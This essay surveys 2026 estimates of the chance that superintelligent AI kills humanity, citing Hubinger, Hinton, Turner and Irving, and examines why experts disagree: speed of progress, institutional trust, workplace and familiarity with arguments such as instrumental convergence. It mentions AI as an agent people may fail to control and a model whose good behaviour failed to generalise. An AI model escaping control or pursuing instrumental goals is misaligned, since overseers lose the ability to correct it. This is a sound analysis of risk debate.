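Several prominent researchers gave new figures in the autumn of 2026, after the summer's incidents and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was over 10 per cent. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also quotes Hubinger as saying he believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

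Geoffrey Hinton soon gave a similar number. He told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." RadarOnline's tabloid report *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) summarised an October speech in which Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, put the chance at one in three over the same period.

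Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, is more worried still. He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, mostly because of what happens in the next few years to a decade. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language account of a Daily Express story, he decided some years ago that the risk was between 10 and 90 per cent and that he could not be more precise. He later concluded that the honest thing was to take the middle. He expects his estimate to stay in that range until people have either survived superintelligence or not.

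Irving's figure is a useful comparison because he accepts much of the pessimists' argument. In an interview with 80,000 Hours he said that instrumental convergence is "basically the right story", that good behaviour in today's models is only slight evidence about superintelligence, and that AI companies should already have slowed down. He would disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about how sure anybody can be that AI will go wrong, and less about how it could. He stays at 50 per cent because he makes a large allowance for model uncertainty.

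Together these figures have moved the public debate towards the pessimists. Few people expected the head of alignment research at a leading AI company to say that his employer's technology might well kill everyone within ten years. Yet Hubinger, Hinton and Turner all estimate that humanity is more likely than not to survive the next decade, and Irving thinks he does not know enough to justify any figure above 90 per cent.

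### What people disagree about

To find the sources of disagreement about AI, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models in *Why They Disagree* to analyse transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including some the guest left unstated. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different people and sorted the points of conflict into five types.

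On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The table compares the most basic points of conflict with what would be expected if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of disagreement about existential risk | Expected share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 29% | 40% |
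| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| What is true now | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

One example is the disagreement between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who has put the risk at less than 0.01 per cent. The two agree about the present state of the technology, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AI systems could make a failure recoverable. LeCun also thinks that people will develop countermeasures to AI as they have to other technologies, while Yampolskiy replies that extinction allows no second chance.

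The study is limited because one podcaster chose all the guests, people do not always give their real reasons in an interview, and language models did most of the analysis. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their review did not cover the later sorting of disagreements. The main result is still plausible, because FRI's months of discussion between sceptics and worried specialists also suggested that the two sides disagreed more about forecasts and causes than about values.

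Evidence can settle questions about causes, but nobody can yet observe what training does to the goals of a superintelligence, which is the causal question that matters most here. FRI's participants had the same difficulty when they looked for an event before 2030 that would change their minds.

### Which explanations the data support

Pessimists often suspect that their critics have not understood the arguments, and there is some evidence for this among AI researchers in general. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that their views fell into two clusters, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject,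 so unfamiliarity could result from low concern as well as cause it.

Before the Harvard event, people who knew a lot about the arguments gave roughly the same estimates as people who knew little, which suggests that ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain the disagreement. The surveys of specialists are stronger evidence, because nearly everyone in them knows the arguments well and their answers still range from 2 to 98 per cent. Ignorance may help to explain why a typical AI researcher says 5 per cent and a typical safety specialist says 20 or 30, but it can't explain why Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI averaged 80.

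The expected speed of progress does affect the estimates. FRI's median expert put the risk by 2100 five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Going from 2 to 10 per cent is a change of about 2.4 bits in log odds, and going from 10 per cent to Soares's 95 is another 7.4. On those figures, agreement about speed would close about a quarter of the gap in log odds between a sceptical expert who expects slow progress and Soares. The link was even weaker in the February 2026 survey. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6 per cent of the variation in their estimates.

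Trust in institutions is harder to assess, because none of these researchers measured it directly. The reasons FRI's panel gave suggest that it matters. Some of its forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not. The median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The explanation remains a reasonable guess until somebody tests it by comparing the same people's estimates of government competence and of the chance of extinction.

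Where people work is one of the best predictors of their estimates in the data. The five respondents from MIRI gave estimates of the risk that averaged almost three times those of respondents from other named organisations. Several explanations fit this difference equally well. Worried people may choose to study the risk, MIRI may hire people who already agree with it, its staff may persuade each other, or they may have learned something that others have missed.

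Irving describes a similar process at AI companies, in which people who trust AI to extend good behaviour to new situations are more likely to stay. He traces his own disagreement with Dario Amodei on this point to conversations at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. His distrust comes partly from an experiment at DeepMind in about 2022, when a model that had learned to avoid racism in factual answers still wrote racist poetry. However, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, a company can select for optimists and still have leaders who worry about the danger.

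A single survey cannot show whether people already held their views when they joined a group or formed them later through persuasion or learning, because it questions them only after they have joined. To find out, researchers would have to question people before they entered the field and follow them for several years, including those who left. Of these surveys, only the Harvard one recorded the same people's views before and after they heard Soares's case, over a period of about an hour.
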